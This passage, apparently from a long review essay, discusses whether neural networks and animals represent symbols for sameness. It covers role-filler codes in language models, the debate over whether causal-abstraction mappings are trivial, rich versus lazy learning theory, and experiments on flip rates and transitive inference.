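They then tested seven large language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b. From each model they took the vector for the period at the end of a list or sentence, assuming that it summarizes the preceding words, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct those words from it. The decoders were always right for short sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" and typically right more than 85% of the time for lists. For complex sentences, they were usually right more than half the time.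 With suitable roles, the decoders did about as well on the substitutes as on the original vectors for lists and short sentences. For complex sentences, they did better on the substitutes, often much better. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, for example, accuracy was 71% with the original vectors and 96% with the substitutes.

These results show that a new decoder can use the information, but not that the language models themselves do. To test whether they do, McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-OSS on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar, with its vectors for the input replaced at all 25 layers. The average accuracy with the best roles was never more than 2.36 percentage points below the model's normal accuracy.

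They could also edit the vectors piece by piece. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" describing the object and added the code for "polite" describing the subject. The model should then respond as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, 90.3% had the intended effect.

Another test by McCoy and colleagues bears on role-filler independence, one of the six language-of-thought properties. They fitted the codes without some combinations of letter and position, such as C in third place, and then used the fitted codes for those combinations. If a network had an unrelated vector for every combination, the codes could do no better than chance at matching the left-out letters to their positions, which with three letters means being right one time in six. The codes did much better than this for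 every network except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and a transformer that interleaved letters.

### Neither eliminated nor merely implemented

McCoy and colleagues use these results to reject eliminativism, the view that the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind, because the networks have symbolic structure in their vectors and depend on it. They also reject implementationalism, the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one underneath, because the networks match symbol systems closely but imperfectly. They favor a view that Smolensky put forward in 1988, which they call limitivism. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, perhaps of more training or greater size, without reaching them.

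The imperfect edits are only moderate evidence for this, because an exactly symbolic network could still respond wrongly to about a tenth of the edits if its roles differ slightly from the ones the researchers guessed. The decoders' results are more persuasive. The decoders were trained on the original vectors but performed better on the substitutes, as we would expect if the originals are noisy versions of a symbolic code.

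None of the tasks was a same-different task, which limits what they imply about equality. A role-filler code specifies which item is in which place, as the variables x and y do, but it doesn't include a state for the relation between the items. The swaps on the small equality network are better evidence for such a state.

Symbolic structure doesn't guarantee success with new combinations either. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that training may produce orderly codes only for the combinations in the training data. If so, finding such codes in a network does not by itself explain why the network generalizes.

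### Can any network match any algorithm?

Each of these studies depends on a mapping from the network's states to the parts of an algorithm. If any mapping is allowed, the result may mean nothing. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive account of implementing a computation, almost any physical object implements almost any program, because someone can always pair the object's states with the program's.

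Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this for causal abstraction. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
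- The network solves the task.

Suppose a network's hidden state always identifies the exact input, and the network can give every answer. If the mapping between its hidden states and an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network. This is roughly because a complicated enough mapping can calculate any variable in the algorithm from the hidden state. After a variable's value is swapped, the mapping can also send the altered state to one that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The network needs only those two properties because the mapping does the computing.

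This would make the argument circular again, because we would be inferring the network's symbols from its success. Success is one of the conditions, and Sutter and colleagues think the others are reasonable in practice. So any successful network would contain the algorithm that computes L and R. It would also contain the algorithm that merely stores the first item.

The experiments suggest that this can also happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated the study of hierarchical equality with flexible non-linear mappings in place of rotations. Accuracy for L and R was now close to perfect in all three layers, so the finding that these variables belong to the first layer no longer held. Even on an untrained network with random weights, accuracy exceeded 80%. But accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first item stayed near 50%, so the mappings they could train were less powerful than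 the ones in the theorem.

They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which represents which of the two names is repeated. Non-linear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which could not do the task.

But when Sutter and colleagues fitted such a mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. So the mapping had memorized its training names, much as a pigeon can memorize its training pictures, and researchers need to test mappings on new items, just as they do with pigeons.

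The original study used only rotations, which can't do much computing of their own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had also tried their method on untrained networks. Swaps stayed at chance in small ones and succeeded more often only when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the 16-number input. A score of 100% in a trained network with 16 units per layer is therefore hard to dismiss as an artifact of the mapping. Sutter and colleagues object that nobody has a principled reason for allowing only rotations. A network might store a variable in a curved pattern that no rotation can isolate, so researchers have to choose between a restricted mapping that may miss real structure and a flexible one that may introduce structure the network lacks. Sutter's team found that linear mappings followed their language model's actual performance during training more closely than non-linear ones did, but they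 could not turn this into a formal justification.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the triviality argument conflates whether a network implements an algorithm with whether saying so explains anything. They accept a loose standard for implementation, since even a contrived mapping lets a researcher manipulate the network so that it behaves as the algorithm predicts, and change one variable while leaving the others alone. They compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem to Piantadosi and Gallistel's proofs, which also derive the existence of an internal structure from behavior without restricting how the structure maps onto the system.

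To show what can be missing, they describe a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes whether the left pair matches (L) and, separately, computes the final answer from all four items in one step. The circuit never computes whether the right pair matches (R), but we can infer R from the other two values, because the right pair matches exactly when L and the final answer agree. So there is a mapping under which the circuit computes L and R. But setting one of the circuit's values is not enough to change L alone; we would have to rewrite how the circuit calculates its answer. If a child solved the task this way, it would be odd to explain the success by saying that the child represents whether the right pair matches.

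In their view, a good explanation predicts what the system will do in untested situations. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and we credit the child with L and R. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect success when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the state we called "same" was at best "same face". The prediction is likely to hold only if the algorithm's variables correspond to states that the system uses for new inputs, and we have no reason to expect that from a contrived mapping.

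They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues as evidence that such predictions can work in language models. Huang and colleagues used only linear mappings to locate the variables that a model uses for a task, and these variables helped predict whether the model would get variants of the task right. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two others, and a variant might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

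This reply avoids the circularity because the evidence for the symbol now includes behavior that wasn't used to find it. It doesn't give a simple answer, though. Almost every successful network implements the symbolic algorithm under some mapping, so that fact alone can't distinguish one successful network from another. The stronger claim, that the algorithm explains what the network does, is a matter of degree and depends on how far the algorithm's predictions extend. Geiger, Harding and Icard also expect the right kind of mapping to differ between tasks and between artificial and biological systems, so rotations won't always be the right choice.

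### Symbols for the problem, networks for the process

Griffiths and colleagues try to settle the larger dispute with Marr's levels of analysis, using symbols to describe the problem and neural networks to describe the process that solves it.

Part of their case is that language models learn from enormous amounts of text that people produced with symbolic systems such as languages, logic and computer code. A network that predicts such text well has to approximate the system behind it. People also live among symbolic systems, so a symbolic description of what they have to learn is useful even if their brains don't store rules.

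Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether trained networks contain symbols. A network might implement a traditional symbol system, or it might work so differently that theories of the mind should drop symbols, and they expect the truth to lie between these possibilities. To settle the matter, they want researchers to examine networks' internal states, design tasks that discriminate better between the accounts, and train networks on more human-like amounts of data. People learn language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while language models learn from trillions.

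The evidence on internal states somewhat weakens the case for their division of labor. McCoy, who helped propose that division, and coauthors argue in the 2026 study that symbols matter in a network's internal processing as well as in the data it learns from. Taylor Webb, who also helped propose it, worked on the Llama study. If both studies are right, symbols describe part of the process, at least approximately, and the levels no longer separate the two sides so neatly. The division could survive in a weaker form, with symbols giving an idealized account of the process and the network's actual activity explaining where that account falls short.

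The appeal to symbolic training data also works better for people and language models than for other solvers. The small equality networks learned from labels that followed a rule, and the trained honeybees learned from sugar rewards that did too. But the ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects had no text, labels or rewards. If they have a state for "same", it must come from evolution or from 25 minutes of watching two objects move.

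## Explaining difficulty by how networks learn

Saying that a solver has a state for "same", wherever that state comes from, doesn't explain why ducklings need 25 minutes and pigeons need thousands of trials. An explanation based on learning has to start from facts about the training, such as how many different items the solver encountered, and about the solver before training. It then has to predict which tasks the solver will learn quickly, slowly or never. The solver's success can test that prediction but can't be one of its premises.

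Geiger and colleagues set this as the goal for models of relational reasoning and describe their own networks as only a first step towards it. They measured how many training examples each task took but had no theory for calculating these numbers. Tong and Pehlevan supply such a theory for pairs.

### Rich and lazy learning

Tong and Pehlevan analyze a network with one hidden layer on a task where each item is a list of d random numbers. They call the items "symbols", but the word has no special meaning there. They draw L items before training and build all the training pairs from them. Half of these pairs are "same" and half are "different". Every test pair uses newly drawn items.

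Learning richness is the degree to which training changes a network's internal representations. In rich learning, the hidden layer adapts to the task. In lazy learning, it responds to inputs almost as it did with its random starting weights, and the network fits its training examples through tiny adjustments.

Tong and Pehlevan set the richness with a number, γ, by which the network divides its output. When γ is close to zero, the division greatly magnifies the output, so tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training examples and the hidden layer changes little. When γ is 1, the weights have to change a lot.

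Rich networks develop detectors for the two relations. Each hidden unit has one set of weights for the first item and another for the second. The two sets can be parallel, meaning that they point in the same direction, or antiparallel, meaning that they point in opposite directions. Suppose that the items are single numbers, a and b. Two units with parallel weights compute a + b and −a − b, and two with antiparallel weights compute a − b and b − a. Each unit replaces a negative result with zero, so the first two add up to |a + b| and the other two to |a − b|. The first sum counts towards "same" and the second counts towards "different", with a weight ρ:

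score = |a + b| − ρ × |a − b|

The network answers "same" if the score is above zero. For 3 and 3, the score is 6 whatever ρ is, because the antiparallel units contribute nothing. For 3 and 5, the score is 8 − 2ρ, so the network is wrong if ρ is 1 and right if ρ is 5. All the errors fall on "different" pairs, and a larger ρ makes them rarer. Tong and Pehlevan calculate that four such units classify a random "different" pair correctly with probability (2/π) × arctan(ρ), which is 50% when ρ is 1 and about 87% when ρ is 5.

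They also use a simplified picture to explain why training leads to these weights. In it, each training pair either adds its items' codes to a unit's weights or subtracts them. For a unit that pushes the output toward "same", the pair AA adds A's code to both sets of weights. The pair AB subtracts A's code from one set and B's from the other, which tends to reduce whichever set responds more strongly. The two sets therefore become alike. For a unit that pushes the output toward "different", the signs reverse. AB pairs strengthen the set that already responds more strongly, while AA pairs keep the sum of the two sets near zero, so the sets become opposites.

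The simulations matched this account. In rich networks, the weights became parallel or antiparallel, and the output weights for "different" grew to about 1.5 times the size of those for "same". In lazy networks, the weights stayed near their starting values and showed no clear structure.

### How many items each kind of network needs

From this structure, Tong and Pehlevan estimate how accurate a rich network will be on new items after training with L items, for L of 3 or more:

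accuracy ≈ ½ + ½ × Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

The first ½ comes from the "same" pairs, which make up half of the test pairs and which the network always gets right. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, and here it gives the chance of recognizing a new "different" pair. This chance grows quickly with L because the network averages over roughly L² − L separate pieces of evidence.

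With three training items, L² − L is 6, and the fraction under the root is 12/14.84, or about 0.81. The root is 0.90, and Φ(0.90) is about 0.82, so the accuracy is about 0.91. With five items, L² − L is 20, the root is 1.64, Φ is 0.95 and the accuracy is about 0.97. With two items, the network doesn't develop the extra weight for "different", so it performs at chance on "different" pairs and scores 75% overall. The formula does not contain d, so a rich network should do equally well with items of ten numbers or a thousand.

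The simulations match the formula closely, but its predictions don't come from training conditions alone. The 13 comes from setting ρ to 1.5, a value Tong and Pehlevan took from trained networks. Their rough theoretical argument gives ρ = 2.

A lazy network can't build the detectors, but it can use a statistical difference between "same" and "different" pairs. The sum of all the numbers in a "same" pair is twice one item's total, while in a "different" pair the two items' totals often partly cancel. Very large sums, positive or negative, are therefore more common for "same" pairs. This clue is weak, and the network needs many items to learn to use it. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the number of items needed to keep the error low grows at most with the square of d, so doubling the length of the items could quadruple the number needed. The simulated lazy networks roughly followed this pattern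 and often needed hundreds or thousands of items.

Lazy networks fail altogether on some related tasks. In transitive equivalence, a learner trains on overlapping equality relations (A goes with B, and B with C) and has to infer the ones it was not taught (A goes with C). *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) predicted from theory that lazy networks would not generalize on this task, and in simulations they did not, while rich networks did. An explanation based on learning needs predictions like this, which rule out success for a specified learner before anyone runs the test.

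### Images, and a case where the richest network did worst

Tong and Pehlevan then gave the same kind of network three image tasks. In one, each image contained two patterns of black and white squares like those that Kim and colleagues used. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns to generalize, and only lazier networks performed worse when the image was larger. The patterns could appear only at positions on a grid, which makes the task easier than if they could appear anywhere.

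The second task used pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares, and counted two shapes as the same even if one was rotated. Richer networks again needed fewer shapes to learn the task, but their accuracy fell somewhat as the images grew. In an earlier study, a network of this type did no better than chance on pentominoes unless it first trained on easier problems. Sufficiently rich networks learned the task without this preparation.

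The third task used photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard collection in 100 categories. Two photographs counted as the same if they showed the same category, and the test used categories absent from training. A network already trained on other photographs turned each image into a list of features, and Tong and Pehlevan's network then compared the lists. Richer networks mostly did better, but the richest, with γ at 1, did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect it fitted the details of the limited training images too closely.

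Richness does not guarantee success. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, deliberately produced a similar result. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits in images whose first ten pixels revealed the answer, then tested them on images in which those pixels were random. The rich network had learned to rely on those pixels and did badly, while the lazy network had used the whole image and did better. Rich learning makes a network specialize in whatever works during training. In a relational task, that is the relation itself if the training items are varied enough to rule out shortcuts.

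### Varied training and the flip rate

Li and Webb studied how varied the training has to be before their transformers develop a symbolic mechanism. Each prompt has one complete example of ABA or ABB and the first two words of another, which the network must finish by the same rule. (The words are arbitrary codes.)

Their main measure is the flip rate. They record the network's internal state at the last word of the example and average it over many ABA prompts, then do the same for ABB prompts. In a new ABA prompt, they leave the words unchanged but subtract the ABA average from the state at the example's last word and add the ABB average. If the network has a state that represents the word's role regardless of which word it is, it should now answer as if the example had been ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which it does.

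| What Li and Webb varied | Condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 50 words | 0% |
| | 100 words | 5% |
| | 500 words or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules | 5% |
| | 10 rules | 95% |
| Share of words that kept to one role in training | None | 98% |
| | All | Near 0% |

The role bias figures come from separate runs with more training data, so the 98% is not comparable with the 5% for two rules. Li and Webb also varied the number of training prompts. The flip rate was near zero with 200 prompts and 100% with 100,000 or more. But networks trained on too few prompts failed the ordinary test too, so this comparison does not separate having the mechanism from succeeding at the task.

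Role bias does separate them. At full bias, half of the words appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, so a network could answer correctly without the rule. It could learn, for instance, that if the example ends in an "A word", the answer is the first of the last two words. On new prompts that kept these roles, networks at every level of bias scored near the ceiling, whether or not they had the mechanism.

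Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that words which had always been A now appeared as B. A network that uses the shortcut gets these examples wrong, because an ABA example now ends in what used to be a "B word". With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks passed this test when trained without bias but failed when trained with full bias. With much larger vocabularies, they passed at every level of bias.

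The match between the flip rate and these failures is weaker in the bias experiments, because Li and Webb measured the flip rate there on the reversed prompts themselves. A network that already gives the opposite rule's answer to such a prompt may switch back to the right answer when they change its state, and this would not count as a flip. The near-zero flip rate at full bias may therefore partly measure the failure itself. The results for vocabulary and rules don't have this problem. All the test words had appeared in training, so the networks had to handle familiar words in new combinations and roles, which is easier than handling the entirely new items that Tong and Pehlevan used.

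### Late symbols and networks without attention

The low flip rates in the table were measured when each network first became accurate. When Li and Webb continued training the networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 words, it was 0% when the network reached 95% accuracy and rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. Until then, one could not tell from the accuracy that the mechanism was missing. This resembles grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly generalizes after much more training, except that these networks already generalized to new prompts.

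A much smaller transformer, with about half a million weights instead of 86 million, skipped the first phase. It took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical solution. If so, limited capacity could lead a learner to the rule, much as a large training set seems to lead pigeons to stop memorizing pairs.

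Li and Webb also tested whether the mechanism depends on the transformer's design. They removed three features that might favor symbols: weights shared between positions, the separate codes that attention uses to seek and offer information, and the multiplication it uses to compare words. The flip rate stayed at 100% in the first two cases and averaged about 90% in the third. A plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Its flip rate also fell as role bias increased. How this network implements the rule is unknown.

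According to these results, a network acquires the state for the role through learning, so that state can't ultimately explain why one network learned more easily than another. The vocabulary, the rules, the bias and the size of the network explain the difference, and the experimenters fixed all of these before training.

### Pigeons as lazy networks

Both network studies found that variety in the training items matters more than practice with the same few. Similarly, pigeons, monkeys and nutcrackers all transferred better after training with more pictures. Experimenters count the pictures directly, so this part of the learning account is not circular.

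Tong and Pehlevan extend the comparison to species, suggesting that a pigeon may be broadly comparable to a lazy network, and humans or language-trained apes to rich ones. They speculate that human brains get some of their capacity for abstraction from unusual plasticity, the ability to change with experience. But the only reason to call a pigeon lazy is that it needs many pictures, and Tong and Pehlevan acknowledge that nobody knows quite how to measure richness in a living brain. Inferring laziness from slow transfer and then using it to explain slow transfer is circular, just like inferring symbols from success and then using them to explain that success.

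The comparison also fits the animals' scores only loosely. The formula for rich networks predicts more than 99% accuracy with eight items, far above what pigeons, monkeys or nutcrackers scored on new pictures after training with eight. By this standard, all three species are far from rich, and a researcher could probably find an intermediate γ to fit each one. But a γ chosen afterwards to fit each species would explain no more than the word "symbol" does.

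Counting trials to mastery could even misidentify which animals are lazy learners and which are rich ones. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge images by one feature or another depending on context. The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster than the rich ones. Tong and Pehlevan's theory concerns how many different items a network needs, not how many trials, because they trained every network well past mastery of its training pairs. So a lazy animal might master its first eight pictures sooner than a rich one and still transfer less.

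### Measuring richness without looking at success

Some measures of richness in artificial networks don't refer to performance. Nam and colleagues propose one that compares a network's activity just before its last layer with its output. In a very rich network, the earlier layers have reduced the input to the few features that the answer requires, so the last layer has almost nothing left to compute. The score runs from 0 (richest) to 1. In one network learning modular arithmetic (arithmetic on a number circle, like hours on a clock), the score was 0.51 when the network had memorized the training examples but got only 5% of the test examples right. After it began to generalize, the score was 0.11 and the test accuracy was 99.8%.

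Measuring only how far representations have moved from their starting point can be misleading. Nam and colleagues trained a network with settings that did little except shrink its weights. Its accuracy stayed at 10%, which is chance for ten digits, yet the similarity of its representations to the initial ones fell from 1.0 to 0.20. A brain might also change a lot during training for reasons unrelated to the task.

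The best available evidence from brains is their pattern of activity. Flesch and colleagues taught 32 adults to judge pictures of trees by the density of their leaves in one context and of their branches in another, and scanned them during the task. Work with networks on a similar task had led to two predictions. In a lazy network, the hidden layer mostly reproduces the structure of the input, so it keeps both features in both contexts. In a rich network, it suppresses the feature that doesn't matter in the current context. Activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex matched the rich pattern. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques on another context-dependent task also supported it, strongly in one animal but not in the other.

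This approach could avoid the circularity because it judges richness from the arrangement of brain activity, not from how well the subject performs. But the scans came after people had learned the task, so they don't show how much the activity had changed. Activity in the early visual cortex didn't match the rich pattern, so richness seems to be a property of particular brain areas and not of a whole animal or species. Also, neither experiment involved sameness.

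In a test for same-different learning, researchers would record from the relevant brain areas of pigeons or monkeys before and after training with a few pictures, then use the change to predict how well each animal would do with new pictures. They would have to measure the change using only the training pictures. If they instead looked for activity that distinguishes new "same" pairs from new "different" ones, they would be measuring in the brain the same success they were trying to predict.

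### Predicting errors

Two learners with the same score can fail on different questions, so the pattern of errors can test a theory better than the average score. Tong and Pehlevan's analysis implies that a rich network's errors all fall on new "different" pairs, which it classifies as "same", while a lazy network's errors come mainly from "same" pairs. An animal's mistakes on new pictures might therefore indicate which kind of network it resembles. This evidence would need careful interpretation, because an animal may prefer one response regardless of the picture, and the lazy result comes from an upper limit on error, not an exact prediction.

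Researchers have already used this kind of test successfully on transitive inference, where a learner who knows that A ranks above B and B above C has to infer that A ranks above C. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, distinguish two ways to do this. A learner who has memorized a ranking can compare two items directly, and finds them easier to tell apart when they are far apart in the ranking. A learner who reasons through new facts one step at a time needs more steps for distant items, and so should make more mistakes on them. Russin and colleagues predicted that people would show the first pattern with familiar items and the second with new ones.

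In one study, 40 people first learned a ranking of seven items. They compared these items more accurately when the two were further apart in the ranking. On new items, with the facts displayed, they were less accurate and slower when the two were further apart. Networks trained from scratch showed the same reversal in accuracy, as did 15 of 18 large language models. The researchers used the items' familiarity to predict which questions people would get wrong. In another study of the same task, *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, networks reached several different solutions, and people's behavior in a large experiment was inconsistent with one class of these solutions.

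Learning accounts of sameness have not reached this point. The networks that Geiger and colleagues trained match people's errors only roughly. Tong and Pehlevan's theory covers only judgments about single pairs, so it doesn't explain why most baboons never learn the relational task.

When Hochmann and colleagues tested five-year-olds on pairs, the children scored either perfectly or close to chance. The sudden rise in Li and Webb's flip rates shows that steady training can produce an abrupt change of mechanism, so this split doesn't count against a learning account. But to predict which children would succeed, a model would need information about the experiences each child had learned from before the test, and none of these models uses it.
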